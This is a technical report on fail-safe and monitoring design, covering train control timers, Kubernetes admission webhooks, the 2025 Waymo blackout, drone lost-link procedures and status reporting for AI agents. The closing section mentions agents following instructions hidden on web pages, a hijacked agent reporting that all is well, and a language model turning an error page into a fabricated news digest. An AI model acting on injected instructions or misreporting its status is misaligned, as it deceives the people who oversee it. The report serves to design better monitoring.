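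A train at 300 km/h needs several kilometres to stop, so when it loses the signal, it must first rely on a permission it received earlier. The European Train Control System (ETCS) is the signalling part of the EU's common standard for railways. Darowski, Peters and Lautenschlager (2026) report in *Systematic Cybersecurity Risk Analysis of European Rail Traffic Management System* that the standard's coverage ranges from the whole network in Belgium and Luxembourg to less than 1% in Germany.

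At ETCS level 2, each train stays in radio contact with a trackside computer called a radio block centre. The centre sends the train a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a point called the end of authority. The on-board computer calculates where the train must start braking for that point and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't, but it can't control the motors.

The train also has a contact timer. The European Railway Agency's *T_NVCONTACT* is the maximum time without a safe message from the centre before the train reacts. It is a national value, so it can differ between countries. According to European Railway Agency's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, a chapter of the ETCS driver's handbook, there are three possible reactions:

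- **Train trip:** the train brakes to a stop, and the driver follows a special procedure before it can move again.
- **Service brake:** the train brakes normally, and the brakes release if a new valid message arrives.
- **No reaction:** the train runs on under its existing authority.

Suppose the radio fails on a train travelling at 300 km/h with 15 km of authority left. When its 20-second contact timer expires, the service brake slows the train by 0.6 metres per second every second (all figures are assumed).

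| Time since the last message | What happens | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 s | The train keeps its speed | 1.7 km |
| 20 s | The timer expires, and the display shows "Communication error" | 1.7 km |
| 20 to 159 s | The train brakes to a standstill | 7.5 km |
| After 159 s | The on-board computer shortens the authority to the train's current position | 7.5 km |

In under three minutes, the train continues on local authority and then stops, and the driver reports to the signaller. The driver may not go on without the signaller's authorisation.

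If the country had chosen "no reaction", the train would have continued at full speed for nearly two minutes, then braked to stop at the end of its authority. As a last resort, according to SIGNAL+DRAHT (2012), emergency braking begins if the train passes the end of its authority without new data from the trackside. So even without a contact timer, the train wouldn't hit another train as long as the track covered by its authority stays clear.

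The contact timer deals with cases where the track does not stay clear. As Darowski and colleagues explain, the centre can extend an authority but can't revoke it, and can shorten it only with the train's cooperation. If a lorry gets stuck on a level crossing after the radio has failed, no emergency stop message can reach the train, but the timer limits how long the train runs without contact.

The timer counts from the time stamp of the last valid message, not from its arrival, according to *RBC/RBC handovers* (2024), an ERTMS Users Group guideline for engineers. A message that spent 15 seconds in a queue leaves only 5 seconds of the 20-second limit. As in OPC UA Safety, this exposes the growing delay from a slowly filling buffer even when messages arrive steadily.

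Planners can also expect silence. The timer's reaction does not apply in registered "radio holes", where everyone knows that coverage is missing.

The border between two radio block centres is harder. A train that can handle only one radio session has to disconnect from the first centre before it calls the second, and neither can stop it in the meantime. The ERTMS Users Group recommends that its authority should reach past the border by at least

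contact timer × maximum speed + the distance at which the driver would start to brake

In the example, the first term is 1.7 km. The guideline also warns against placing a border where the power supply changes, because a train that the timer stops on a stretch without power may be unable to start again.

Stopping near the border can cause another problem. The train measures its position only approximately, and the system assigns it to the second centre once its front *might* have crossed. If the train stops just short of the border, the second centre may be in charge of the train but have no control over the track beneath it. When the guideline came out in June 2024, the railways had not agreed on a solution.

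### Permissions that lapse unless renewed

A machine can receive a stop command only while the channel works. If it instead runs on a permission that expires unless renewed over the channel, it stops once the signal is lost and the permission runs out. The watchdog in a safety controller and the contact timer both work this way. Programmers use the same method when they grant a server the right to change a file for ten seconds at a time, which they call a lease.

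Silence then has a definite meaning. Unlike an empty alarm list, an expired permission always means "stop".

The European Patent Office's record for *Railway Train Safety Monitoring and Processing Method Based on Radio Block Center* (2015) describes a method for CTCS-3, a Chinese train control system similar to ETCS level 2. If a radio block centre loses contact with the equipment that controls the points and signals, it can no longer determine whether the track is safe. The centre then deliberately stops sending messages to every train in the affected area and every train whose authority extends into it. The contact timers on those trains should then expire and trigger the trains' response to lost contact.

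The issuer of a lapsing permission can also infer when the holder has stopped:

latest stopping time = time of the last permission + its lifetime + time needed to stop + clock error

With the figures for the train and a clock error of one second, this is 160 seconds after the last message. The inference fails if the holder's timer is broken or set to "no reaction". The signaller also can't tell from it where the train is, so they still have to keep the whole authority clear until someone has spoken to the driver.

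Choosing the lifetime involves the same trade-off as choosing any timeout.

### The cost of stopping too readily

*Performance Evaluation of Train Moving-Block Control* (Neglia, Alouf and colleagues, 2016) studies needless stops on metro lines built by Alstom. Each train regularly reports its position, and a ground controller replies with the farthest point the train may reach. If no valid reply arrives before a timer expires, the train makes an emergency stop.

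Every message travels over two radio channels. If each copy gets lost with probability *p*, independently of the other, an exchange fails when both copies of the report or both copies of the reply are lost:

chance of a failed exchange = 1 − (1 − *p*²)²

For *p* = 5%, the chance that an exchange fails is 0.5%. A 2.5-second timer allows the train two or three exchanges. The chance that two in a row fail is about 1 in 40,000, and for three in a row it is about 1 in 8 million.

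In their simulations, however, the 2.5-second timer caused needless stops even when this random loss was close to zero. The train has one radio at the front and one at the back, and each briefly loses its connection when it switches to the next access point along the track. If both switch at nearly the same moment, two exchanges can fail, and the third reply may arrive too late. The formula does not account for this common-cause failure.

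Moving the access points or using a longer timer can reduce the problem. With the 5.5-second timer that Neglia and colleagues also tested, however, a train at 22 metres per second runs up to 66 metres further on old information. They cite an earlier analysis of a planned version of ETCS, which found that the official limits for radio quality could lead to a needless emergency stop every 30 minutes.

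Even if each train makes only one needless stop per 10,000 hours, a line with 50 trains running 20 hours a day averages one every ten days. These stops can be dangerous. The train may be stuck in a tunnel, passengers may climb out onto the track, and the trains behind may have to make emergency stops.

A machine that stops easily is also easy to attack. Darowski and colleagues mention that in 2023 someone halted trains in Poland by broadcasting a stop command over the radio. Jamming a radio link that trains need for permission to move would have much the same effect.

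Frequent false alarms also lead people to switch off the protection. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, its chief electronics technician testified that the general alarm no longer sounded automatically, because managers didn't want false alarms to wake the crew at night. Even a short bypass adds a lot of risk. If operators bypass an excellent shutdown system, with a probability of failure on demand of 0.0026, for two weeks a year, it is out of action 3.8% of the time. The bypass contributes about 15 times as much risk as the hardware.

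### One out of two or two out of three

Adding channels can reduce missed trips or needless ones, depending on the voting rule. In a one-out-of-two (1oo2) system, either channel can stop the plant. A two-out-of-three (2oo3) system stops it only if at least two channels signal a trip.

A 1oo2 system misses a real emergency only if both channels are dead, for which the earlier formula was (λ*T*)²/3. A 2oo3 system misses it if any two of its three channels are dead. There are three such pairs, so

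PFD of 2oo3 = 3 × (λ*T*)²/3 = (λ*T*)²

The third channel makes a missed trip three times as likely as in the 1oo2 system, but it prevents most needless trips because one faulty channel can no longer stop the plant alone.

The table uses the alarm channel from before, with 10⁻⁵ hidden dangerous failures per hour and yearly tests. It also assumes that each channel signals a needless trip once in ten years and that repairs take 8 hours. The right half assumes that a tenth of each kind of failure affects all channels at once.

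| System | PFD, independent failures | Needless trips, independent failures | PFD, a tenth shared | Needless trips, a tenth shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.044 | One in 10 years | 0.044 | One in 10 years |
| 1oo2 | 0.0026 | One in 5 years | 0.0065 | One in 5.3 years |
| 2oo3 | 0.0077 | One in 18,000 years | 0.011 | One in 100 years |

The figure of 18,000 years is unrealistic because it assumes that nothing affects two channels at once. When shared failures are included, the 2oo3 system still has about a nineteenth as many needless trips as the 1oo2 system, but about 1.6 times the chance of missing an emergency. That seems a good trade for a plant where a sudden shutdown is expensive or dangerous. The 2oo3 system's PFD of 0.011 falls just short of SIL 2, but testing the system every 11 months instead of every 12 would bring it up to that level.

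The designer of a two-out-of-three (2oo3) shutdown system has to decide how to count a channel that has gone silent. If silence counts as a vote to stop, either of the other two channels can trip the plant, so the system works like a one-out-of-two (1oo2) system. If silence counts as a vote to continue, both remaining channels have to agree, and a hidden fault in either one prevents a trip.

Voting also adds delay. The metro system's controllers are voting systems whose processors repeat the same calculation in step with a clock. According to Neglia and colleagues, a message may wait hundreds of milliseconds for the next clock tick, while the network delays it by only tens of milliseconds. A time budget that counted only network delay would therefore omit most of the total.

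### An admission check that doesn't answer

In Kubernetes, the software that manages OpenAI's clusters, a single setting determines whether the system stops or continues. Requests to create, change or delete something go to a central program called the API server. An administrator can have the API server send a request to another program, called an admission webhook, for checking before accepting it. A webhook might reject any program set to run with full control of its machine.

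In Kubernetes, the `failurePolicy` setting determines what happens if an admission webhook crashes or responds too late. With `Fail`, the API server rejects the request (failing closed), and with `Ignore`, it accepts the request unchecked (failing open). Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* gives `Fail` as the default.

Suppose a cluster handles 10,000 such requests a day and the webhook is unavailable 0.1% of the time. `Fail` rejects about ten requests a day, nearly all of them harmless. `Ignore` lets about ten a day through unchecked, and if one request in 1,000 breaks a rule, a forbidden one gets in about every 100 days. An attacker who can overload the webhook can get forbidden requests through much more often.

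Failing closed can also make an outage worse. When some machines fail, Kubernetes updates the status of the programs on them so that traffic goes elsewhere. Those updates may trigger the webhook, and a large number of them may make it time out. The updates are then rejected, and traffic keeps going to the failed machines for longer.

The webhook can block its own repair. If it runs inside the cluster and its machine fails, Kubernetes tries to start a new copy elsewhere, but the request to do so needs approval from the webhook that isn't running. *Lesson in Kubelings*, an iximiuz Labs training exercise based on a real outage described by the company Jetstack, shows a cluster that can't recover for this reason. The usual remedy is to exempt the webhook's own programs from the check, which creates a small gap that administrators have to guard by other means.

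Gatekeeper is a widely used policy checker for Kubernetes. According to Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed*, its rules don't apply by default while its webhook is down, and a later audit is supposed to find whatever got through. That is enough for a badly configured program that someone can remove the next day, but an audit can't undo a request that deletes the only copy of some data, or the actions of an AI workload that should have been paused first.

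A system can also combine the two policies. Some webhooks edit requests, for instance by adding a missing security setting. The Kubernetes guide recommends letting these fail open and having a separate check inspect the final result. For simple rules, that check can run inside the API server, so it doesn't depend on a network connection.

### Machines with no safe state

An airliner can't stop in the air, so when it loses a signal it needs, it has to keep flying with what still works. Designers therefore duplicate its sensors and computers and plan reduced modes of operation.

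On 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. Voting among the three sensors couldn't help because the ice affected more than one at about the same time. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode with less protection against stalling. The speed readings were valid again after about a minute, but by then one of the pilots had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

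Giving control to the crew was a reasonable response, since a computer without a valid speed can't fly normally. But the pilots received the aircraft at night, without warning, and with the same missing information. A procedure for this situation existed. It called for fixed settings of nose angle and engine thrust, which keep the aircraft level without any speed reading, and the crew didn't use it. A hand-over to a person needs its own time budget, including the time it takes to understand what has failed. (Remote supervisors of drones and robotaxis have the same problem.)

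A ventilator that breathes for a patient can't safely shut off either. If it loses its connection to the nurses' central display, it should keep working with its current settings and sound its own alarm. If the mains power fails, a battery takes over. In a mode where the patient starts each breath, many ventilators begin breathing for the patient if the patient doesn't start a breath for about 20 seconds. If the machine itself fails, a valve typically opens so that the patient can draw in room air, but this doesn't help someone who can't breathe at all.

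That patient depends on a nurse with a hand-squeezed bag. Brain damage can begin after about four minutes without oxygen, and sooner in someone whose lungs are already failing. If the alarm takes 20 seconds to sound, the nurse takes 60 seconds to arrive, and the bag takes 30 seconds to connect, the response takes 110 seconds. That is fast enough only if the bag is at the bedside and the nurse hears the alarm.

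## Remote supervision of vehicles, drones and plants run by AI

The person who supervises a driverless taxi may be in another country and sees the car only through its link, whereas a nurse can reach a ventilator in about a minute. If the link is slow or dead, the supervisor can't step in, so the car needs a safe way to continue or stop on its own.

### What crosses the link to a driverless car

In remote driving, a person steers the car over the link, while in remote assistance a person only advises a car that drives itself. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, relies on remote assistance. Its agents answer queries from the driving software, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

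| Message | Example | If it arrives late or never |
|---|---|---|
| Status, from the car | Position, speed, battery level, faults | Staff act on an old picture |
| Request, from the car | A question about whether a junction is clear | The car waits |
| Answer, to the car | "Proceed", or a path around a parked lorry | The car waits, or gets advice about a scene that has changed |
| Instruction, to one car or the fleet | Pull over, or avoid a closed street | Cars keep driving into the closed street |

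A late answer from a remote operator can be worse than no answer. If "proceed" takes 20 seconds to arrive, a pedestrian may have stepped into the road by then. The car therefore has to check the road itself before acting on the answer, and the answer should expire after a few seconds.

The car also has to be able to do anything that can't wait for a person without using the link, including braking, steering and detecting its own faults. At 50 km/h, it covers 25 metres in 1.8 seconds, too little time for a remote operator to look at the camera pictures and respond.

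A self-driving car can't depend on its remote link to end a trip safely. When a trip can't or shouldn't continue, the car needs to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the danger. The best stop depends on what still works. A car that has lost only its link can look for a parking space, while a car whose main computer has failed may only be able to brake in its lane and switch on its hazard lights.

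When a car waits at a junction for a remote supervisor's answer, nothing has failed, and its software treats the stop as brief. But if the answer takes ten minutes, the car is in effect parked in an unsuitable place.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The homes and businesses made up nearly a third of the customers of the local utility, PG&E (Fortune, 2025).

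Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the fire, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, however, the software asks an agent to confirm that it can go, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) later gave this sequence to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which authorises paid robotaxi rides:

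| Approximate time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals, and its cars cross them without notable problems |
| 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual volume, and answers slow down |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up parking and recalls |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

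The filing doesn't explain why the surge came five hours after the first dark signals. The sun set shortly before 5 pm, so darkness may have made the junctions harder for the software to judge.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car later drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by the county transport agency SFCTA, counts at least 63 such retrievals, which is consistent with that percentage. Both that report and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) give the number of stalled robotaxis as over 1,500, but only 829 were in the area, so that figure must be the number of stops.

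Even the number of stops is a rough measure of the harm. Waymo points out that it includes ordinary traffic jams. It also counts a two-minute stop and a two-hour stop equally, and at a city hearing in March 2026 the company declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic. (It had at first withheld the number of stops too, citing trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported.)

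According to SFCTA, at least three cars obstructed emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

The city's dispatchers also struggled to reach Waymo by phone. They called its first-responder hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo blamed this delay too on the surge in requests from its cars. The hotline should have been a second way to get a car moved, but it failed at the same time as the first.

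### Overload on a working link

According to Waymo, the requests reached the company and the agents answered them, but too slowly. Heartbeat monitoring would not have detected this delay, because the heartbeats would have continued. The agents are part of the channel, and there were too few of them to handle the load.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for its whole fleet. The fleet had about 3,000 cars, or about 43 per agent on duty. KQED, however, gives 70 as the number of agents Waymo employs.

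The figures in this example are assumptions. Twenty agents are free to help San Francisco, and each answer takes 30 seconds, so they can give 40 answers a minute. There are 500 cars in the dark area, and each drives for 5 minutes between requests. If no car had to wait, the cars would send 100 requests a minute, 2.5 times as many as the agents can answer.

The queue can't grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. With 40 answers a minute for 500 cars, each car gets an answer every 12.5 minutes. It spends 5 of those minutes driving and the rest waiting:

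average wait = cars / answers per minute − driving time between requests = 500/40 − 5 = 7.5 minutes

At any moment, 40 × 7.5 = 300 of the 500 cars are standing still. The formula holds only when the agents are overloaded. Otherwise, a car waits little longer than the 30 seconds an agent takes to answer.

| Situation | Driving time between requests | Agents | Cars standing still | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
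| Ordinary day | 50 min | 20 | 5 | 0.5 min |
| Power cut | 5 min | 20 | 300 | 7.5 min |
| Power cut, twice the agents | 5 min | 40 | 100 | 1.25 min |
| Power cut, half the requests | 10 min | 20 | 100 | 2.5 min |
| Power cut, a quarter of the requests | 20 min | 20 | 12 | 0.5 min |

Cutting requests to a quarter eliminates the queue without extra staff. Eliminating it by adding agents would take at least 46 of them, who would have little to do on an ordinary day.

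Waymo's main fix lets it mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to send fewer requests. It has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. In the example, requests jump from 10 to 100 a minute, so such an alert could fire within a minute or two. On the evening of the actual blackout, Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge.

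CBS News instead reports that the cars stopped because they lost contact with their base when the 5G mobile network failed. Waymo's answer to the CPUC about the stops doesn't mention this. Some cars may well have lost their connection, since mobile masts need power too, but overload is the better-supported explanation because Waymo's filing is more specific and the company had to answer for it to a regulator.

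### A stop that is safe for one car

Waiting is a cautious choice for a single car that can't judge a junction. Other drivers go around it, and an agent soon answers. Waymo introduced the confirmations early in its deployment and says they worked during smaller outages.

Suppose that an area has 400 dark junctions and that each stopped car has a 5% chance of blocking a fire engine's way through its junction. A fire engine that crosses ten junctions has a 0.6% chance of meeting a blocked one if 5 cars have stopped, and a 32% chance if 300 have. Each car makes the same decision in both cases, and its software cannot detect the difference from its own junction alone.

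Robotaxis also block each other. Stanford CIS describes pictures of this and notes that some cars may have to move before others can. This is hard to arrange if the software and the agents treat each car as independent.

According to the filing, the cars wait until an agent responds. One remedy is a timeout, so that after a minute a car stops waiting and, if it can do so safely, turns right and parks out of the way. The car should decide this itself, because an instruction to park would have to come over the link from the same overloaded company. Several hundred cars looking for kerb space at once may not all find it, so the company should also stop sending cars into the area.

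Waiting also uses energy. In July 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reported that Waymos idling in holiday gridlock had run out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. A car with an empty battery can't follow a remote instruction to move, so a car in a jam needs to leave for a parking space while it still has enough charge to get there.

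An earthquake could combine all of these problems with damaged roads and a mobile network outage. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor quoted in Cyprus Mail, argued that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations. A backup centre would help if the main one lost power, but it would help with an overload like December's only if it had its own staff.

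### What regulators required

California tightened its rules in 2026, but much of the change was under way before the power cut. A 2024 state law, AB 1777, already required companies, from July 2026, to staff a phone line that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds, compared with the 53 minutes the dispatcher spent on hold.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* repeats the 30-second limit and says local emergency officials can order cars out of an area. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* adds that a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes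 of such an order. It also lists training requirements for remote assistants and dates the proposed regulations to October 2025, two months before the outage.

Like an alarm receiving centre, the phone line needs to be tested under load, for example by sending the agents a flood of simulated requests before the city's dispatchers call. The order to leave an area may also fail in an emergency, because a car stuck in gridlock can't leave.

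The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) asked Waymo in May 2026 how it protects riders and the public during major disruptions, and approved the company's expansion in August. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the San Francisco outage and the risk that stopped cars could block its trolley tracks. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) ruled the objection out of scope, partly because the DMV is responsible for safe operation on the road. The approval is therefore weak evidence that Waymo has solved the problem of keeping people safe during major disruptions.

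Another state law, SB 1246, fines companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $10,000 and reports that companies must also provide stronger operator support from 2028. A 40-minute delay like the ambulance's would be long enough for a fine, but a 20-minute delay would not, even though it could easily kill a patient.

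In November 2026, California took Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). This was the most drastic restriction, and it was unrelated to the remote supervision link.

### Drones that lose their link

Drone operators program a lost-link procedure before take-off, because a drone can't stop and wait at a junction as a car can, and most drones can't stay in the air for long. European product rules require several classes of small drone to have a reliable and predictable way to recover the link or end the flight. In the United States, a larger drone with a transponder can broadcast code 7400 to alert air traffic controllers that it has lost its link.

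A complete lost-link procedure specifies how long the drone waits before treating the link as lost, and the height and route it then flies. It also specifies where the drone holds while it tries to reconnect, when it stops trying, and where it lands. Air traffic controllers need this information in advance because they have to keep other aircraft away from a drone that nobody can redirect.

The battery has to last for the whole procedure. Suppose a drone is 5 km from home, flies at 15 metres per second and faces a headwind of 5 metres per second.

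| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Wait for the timeout | 10 s |
| Climb to a safe height | 20 s |
| Hold and try to reconnect | 120 s |
| Fly home at 10 m/s over the ground | 500 s |
| Descend and land | 40 s |
| Total | 690 s |

The drone needs 11.5 minutes of battery in reserve at this point in the flight. Without the wind, it would need under 9 minutes, so a reserve calculated for calm air could run out on the way home.

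The procedure also relies on equipment that may fail together with the link. A jammer that blocks the radio link may also block satellite navigation, and a drone can't fly home without a position fix. It could instead descend slowly where it is, which is reasonable over a field but not over a motorway.

The procedure a vehicle follows when it loses its control link can itself contain a hidden fault. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link, and a software fault prevented it from following its programmed return. It entered restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control. Operators can test for such faults by deliberately cutting the link over a safe area.

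Delivery drones could have the same problem as San Francisco. If 40 drones use the same radio mast and it fails, all 40 may head for the same landing pad at the same height. Someone has to plan procedures for the whole fleet that give the drones different heights and landing sites.

### AI in industrial plants

In December 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and networks that run physical equipment, such as the reactor's controller. The voluntary guidance asks operators to keep people responsible for decisions that affect safety and to make sure an AI system can fail without disrupting critical operations. It also strongly advises against letting large language models make safety decisions.

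For links to outside networks, the guidance favours designs in which the plant sends out the data the AI system needs, without giving outside systems standing access to the plant. Suppose an AI service in the cloud looks for the most efficient reactor temperature. The plant sends it readings every minute, and an operator reviews its recommendation once an hour and enters it by hand. An attacker who takes over the service can send bad advice but can't move the steam valve. This arrangement is too slow for an AI system that adjusts the valve every second. Such a system needs either a connection back into the plant or a computer on site.

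If the AI system controls the valve, the local controller can reject settings outside fixed limits and let each accepted setting expire. When the connection fails, the controller could hold the last setting for ten minutes and then return to a conservative one. The operators need enough practice to run the plant that way, and they can lose that skill if the AI system has done the work for years.

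*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that human intervention offers limited protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to act. For example, if an AI system opens a steam valve and the operator has three minutes to stop the steam, the operator can't spend two of them working out why the system opened the valve.

### Protection that works without the AI or the cloud

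The reactor is safest with a separate shutdown system that has its own temperature sensor, its own logic and a direct wire to the steam valve. This system cuts the steam at 350 °C, even if the AI system recommends otherwise or the network is down.

Suppose that the AI system lets the reactor overheat once in ten years and that the shutdown system fails on 1% of demands. If the two are independent, the vessel bursts about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose that they share a temperature sensor, and that a tenth of the overheating events happen because this sensor reads too low. The shutdown system misses all of those, so

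bursts per year = 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.011

or about one in 92 years. Sharing one inexpensive sensor makes the plant eleven times more dangerous.

Similarly, if a shutdown needs an answer from a cloud service that is available 99.9% of the time, the shutdown's probability of failure on demand is at least 0.001. This rules out SIL 3, however good the sensor and valve are.

Independent protection costs money to buy and test, and it also limits what the AI system can do. The shutdown system would stop the AI system from briefly running the reactor at 355 °C to improve the yield, even if it could do so safely, because a simple temperature limit doesn't distinguish a well-controlled excursion from the start of a runaway reaction. Operators will be tempted to raise the 350 °C limit, but they should do so only after a new safety analysis, since the AI system's good record below that temperature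 is weak evidence of what would happen above it.

Local protection also can't supply information that only the remote side has. A car's sensors can't detect a fire two streets away, so the car still needs a link to receive instructions to stay out of the area.

If driverless cars need fewer confirmations from remote agents, they are less likely to block a junction, but an agent is also less likely to catch a mistake before a car enters one. Removing the agents would add 0.7 dangerous crossings over the 7,000 dark signals of that Saturday if they prevented one dangerous crossing per 10,000 crossings, and 70 if they prevented one per 100. Waymo's account to the CPUC doesn't include how often an agent told a car not to go, which is the figure needed to settle this.

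## Status reporting by AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools, such as a web browser, a database or an email account. A program carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results to it until the task is finished. The reactor plant might use an agent to order spare parts. Nobody watches the agent work, so the people responsible for it depend on a status channel, much as the control room operators do.

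### Five conditions that pass the same health check

Kubernetes can check a web server by sending it a small request every few seconds and restarting it if no answer comes. Answering requests is most of what a web server does, so an answer is fairly good evidence that it works. The ordering agent could pass the same check in all of these conditions:

| What the agent is doing | Health check | What someone should do |
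|---|---|---|
| Comparing prices | Passes | Nothing |
| Waiting for a manager to approve an order | Passes | Remind the manager |
| Waiting because the model's provider limits its requests | Passes | Wait, or buy more capacity |
| Stuck on a supplier's website that never finishes loading | Passes | Restart the agent |
| Following instructions that an attacker hid on a web page | Passes | Isolate the agent immediately |

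*Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that classical failure detectors assume a component is either working or crashed, and that an outside observer can tell which. But an agent can return HTTP 200, the web's standard success code, along with a bad plan.

A health check can cause a failure. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes gateways that pass requests to model providers and handle all their traffic in a single thread. If the health check makes that thread wait for a database, every other request waits too. A half-second query every 10 seconds would freeze the gateway 5% of the time.

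*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) analysed bug reports about agents and found that the most common symptom was a silent error, which users noticed only by checking evidence such as tool logs or changed files. It also counted nine hangs, in which an agent stopped responding or stayed in a "working" or "waiting" state without visible progress.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives a more detailed record of one personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. It documents 22 failures over eight weeks that went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. In one of them, a logging bug saved an error page where the system expected news. The language model turned the page into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the user received as a routine digest.

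Checks in Wu's system had also failed silently. Sixty-seven of them had been running empty commands for months, and a text-encoding quirk had stopped a monitoring script for seven days. People reading the system's output caught about 70% of the failures. That figure doesn't show how often automatic checks work, because Wu included only incidents in which every automatic indicator had reported no problem. The study covers only one system, and the AI model that helped build it and drafted the paper also helped Wu classify the failures.

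### What a missing record means

OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for recording what software does. Its conventions for generative AI define standard names for model calls, tool calls and agent runs. The software records each of these operations as a span, which it exports when the operation ends. Many installations keep only a sample of their spans to save storage.

Tracing works well for investigating past delays, such as why last week's orders took so long. But *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a missing span may mean that nothing happened, that sampling removed the record, or that the agent died. OpenTelemetry leaves each alerting system to decide which explanation applies.

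If the ordering agent finishes one operation a minute and the system keeps a random tenth of the spans, a healthy agent has a 4% chance of leaving no record in a given half hour. A tool call that hangs never appears, because its span is recorded only when the call ends. Short states can also be missed. If a program exports its state once a minute, a 10-second interruption has a one in six chance of showing up.

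An operator could send an agent's status through OpenTelemetry and write a local rule for handling missing reports. Gosmar and colleagues accept this, but they want every system to use the same states and the same rule so that one dashboard can show agents from different makers.

### The Agent Status Protocol

The Agent Status Protocol (ASP) is a proposed protocol for AI agents to report their status. Version 0.1 is dated 16 October 2026, and no standards body has reviewed or endorsed it. Agents send short messages to a status server, which forwards changes to dashboards and other programs. The messages contain states but no prompts or model outputs.

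An agent's state has five parts that can change independently: its lifecycle (such as idle or busy), its health, the state of each task, its turn in any group conversation, and any restriction placed on it. An ordering agent, for example, can therefore appear as "busy", "rate-limited" and "awaiting approval" at once, which a single healthy-or-not signal can't show.

When an agent registers, it must declare a heartbeat interval of 1 to 300 seconds. If the server receives nothing from the agent for 2.5 intervals, it must mark the agent "unreachable" and notify all subscribers to the agent's state. In the draft's example, an agent with a 10-second interval sends its last message at 17:01:39, and the server marks it unreachable at 17:02:04. The factor of 2.5 leaves room for one lost heartbeat and some delay. Operators may change the factor, but not to less than 2.

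This is the same 25-second timeout that produced 0.86 false alarms a day for one sender when the network lost 1% of heartbeats independently. At that rate, fifty agents would produce 43 a day. ASP messages travel over HTTP, which normally resends lost packets, so the real number is probably lower. At the longest permitted interval, false alarms should be rare, but the server may take 12.5 minutes to detect a dead agent.

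When an agent becomes unreachable, the server should keep displaying its last known task but mark it as stale. FirstEnergy's charts kept plotting the last valid value without any such mark.

Several optional or supporting mechanisms deal with less obvious failures:

- **Progress counter.** An agent can declare how long it may go without progress. It then has to include a counter in every heartbeat and raise the counter after each completed step, such as a model call or a tool call. If a task is in progress and the counter doesn't rise for the declared time, the server marks the agent "stalled". Tasks that wait by design, for example for approval, don't count.
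- **Time limit.** An agent can declare a maximum duration for a task, after which the server may mark it as timed out.
- **Probe.** If the heartbeats stop, the server may send one request to an address that the agent has provided. An answer suggests that the agent is running and its reporting path has failed. The agent stays "unreachable" either way, and agents behind most firewalls can't offer such an address.
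- **Sequence numbers.** Each sender numbers its messages in rising order. A late message with a lower number goes into the history but doesn't overwrite the current state.

ASP's sequence numbers are weaker than the monitoring number in OPC UA Safety. They must increase, but not necessarily by one, so a jump from 41 to 43 doesn't prove that a message is missing. The draft also has no rule that registering again resets the count. If an agent restarts from 1 after a crash, the server could treat its new reports as old ones. OPC UA Safety has a rule for restarts, and ASP probably needs one too.

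### Who may overrule the agent

An attacker who controls an agent can make it report that all is well. ASP therefore accepts reports about an agent from other sources and ranks them. One such source is a guardrail, a component that screens what an agent receives or produces.

| Conflict | Which report prevails | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| The server marks the agent unreachable, though its last report was "busy" | The server's | Any new message from the agent |
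| A supervisor program reports a crash | The supervisor's | Any new message from the agent |
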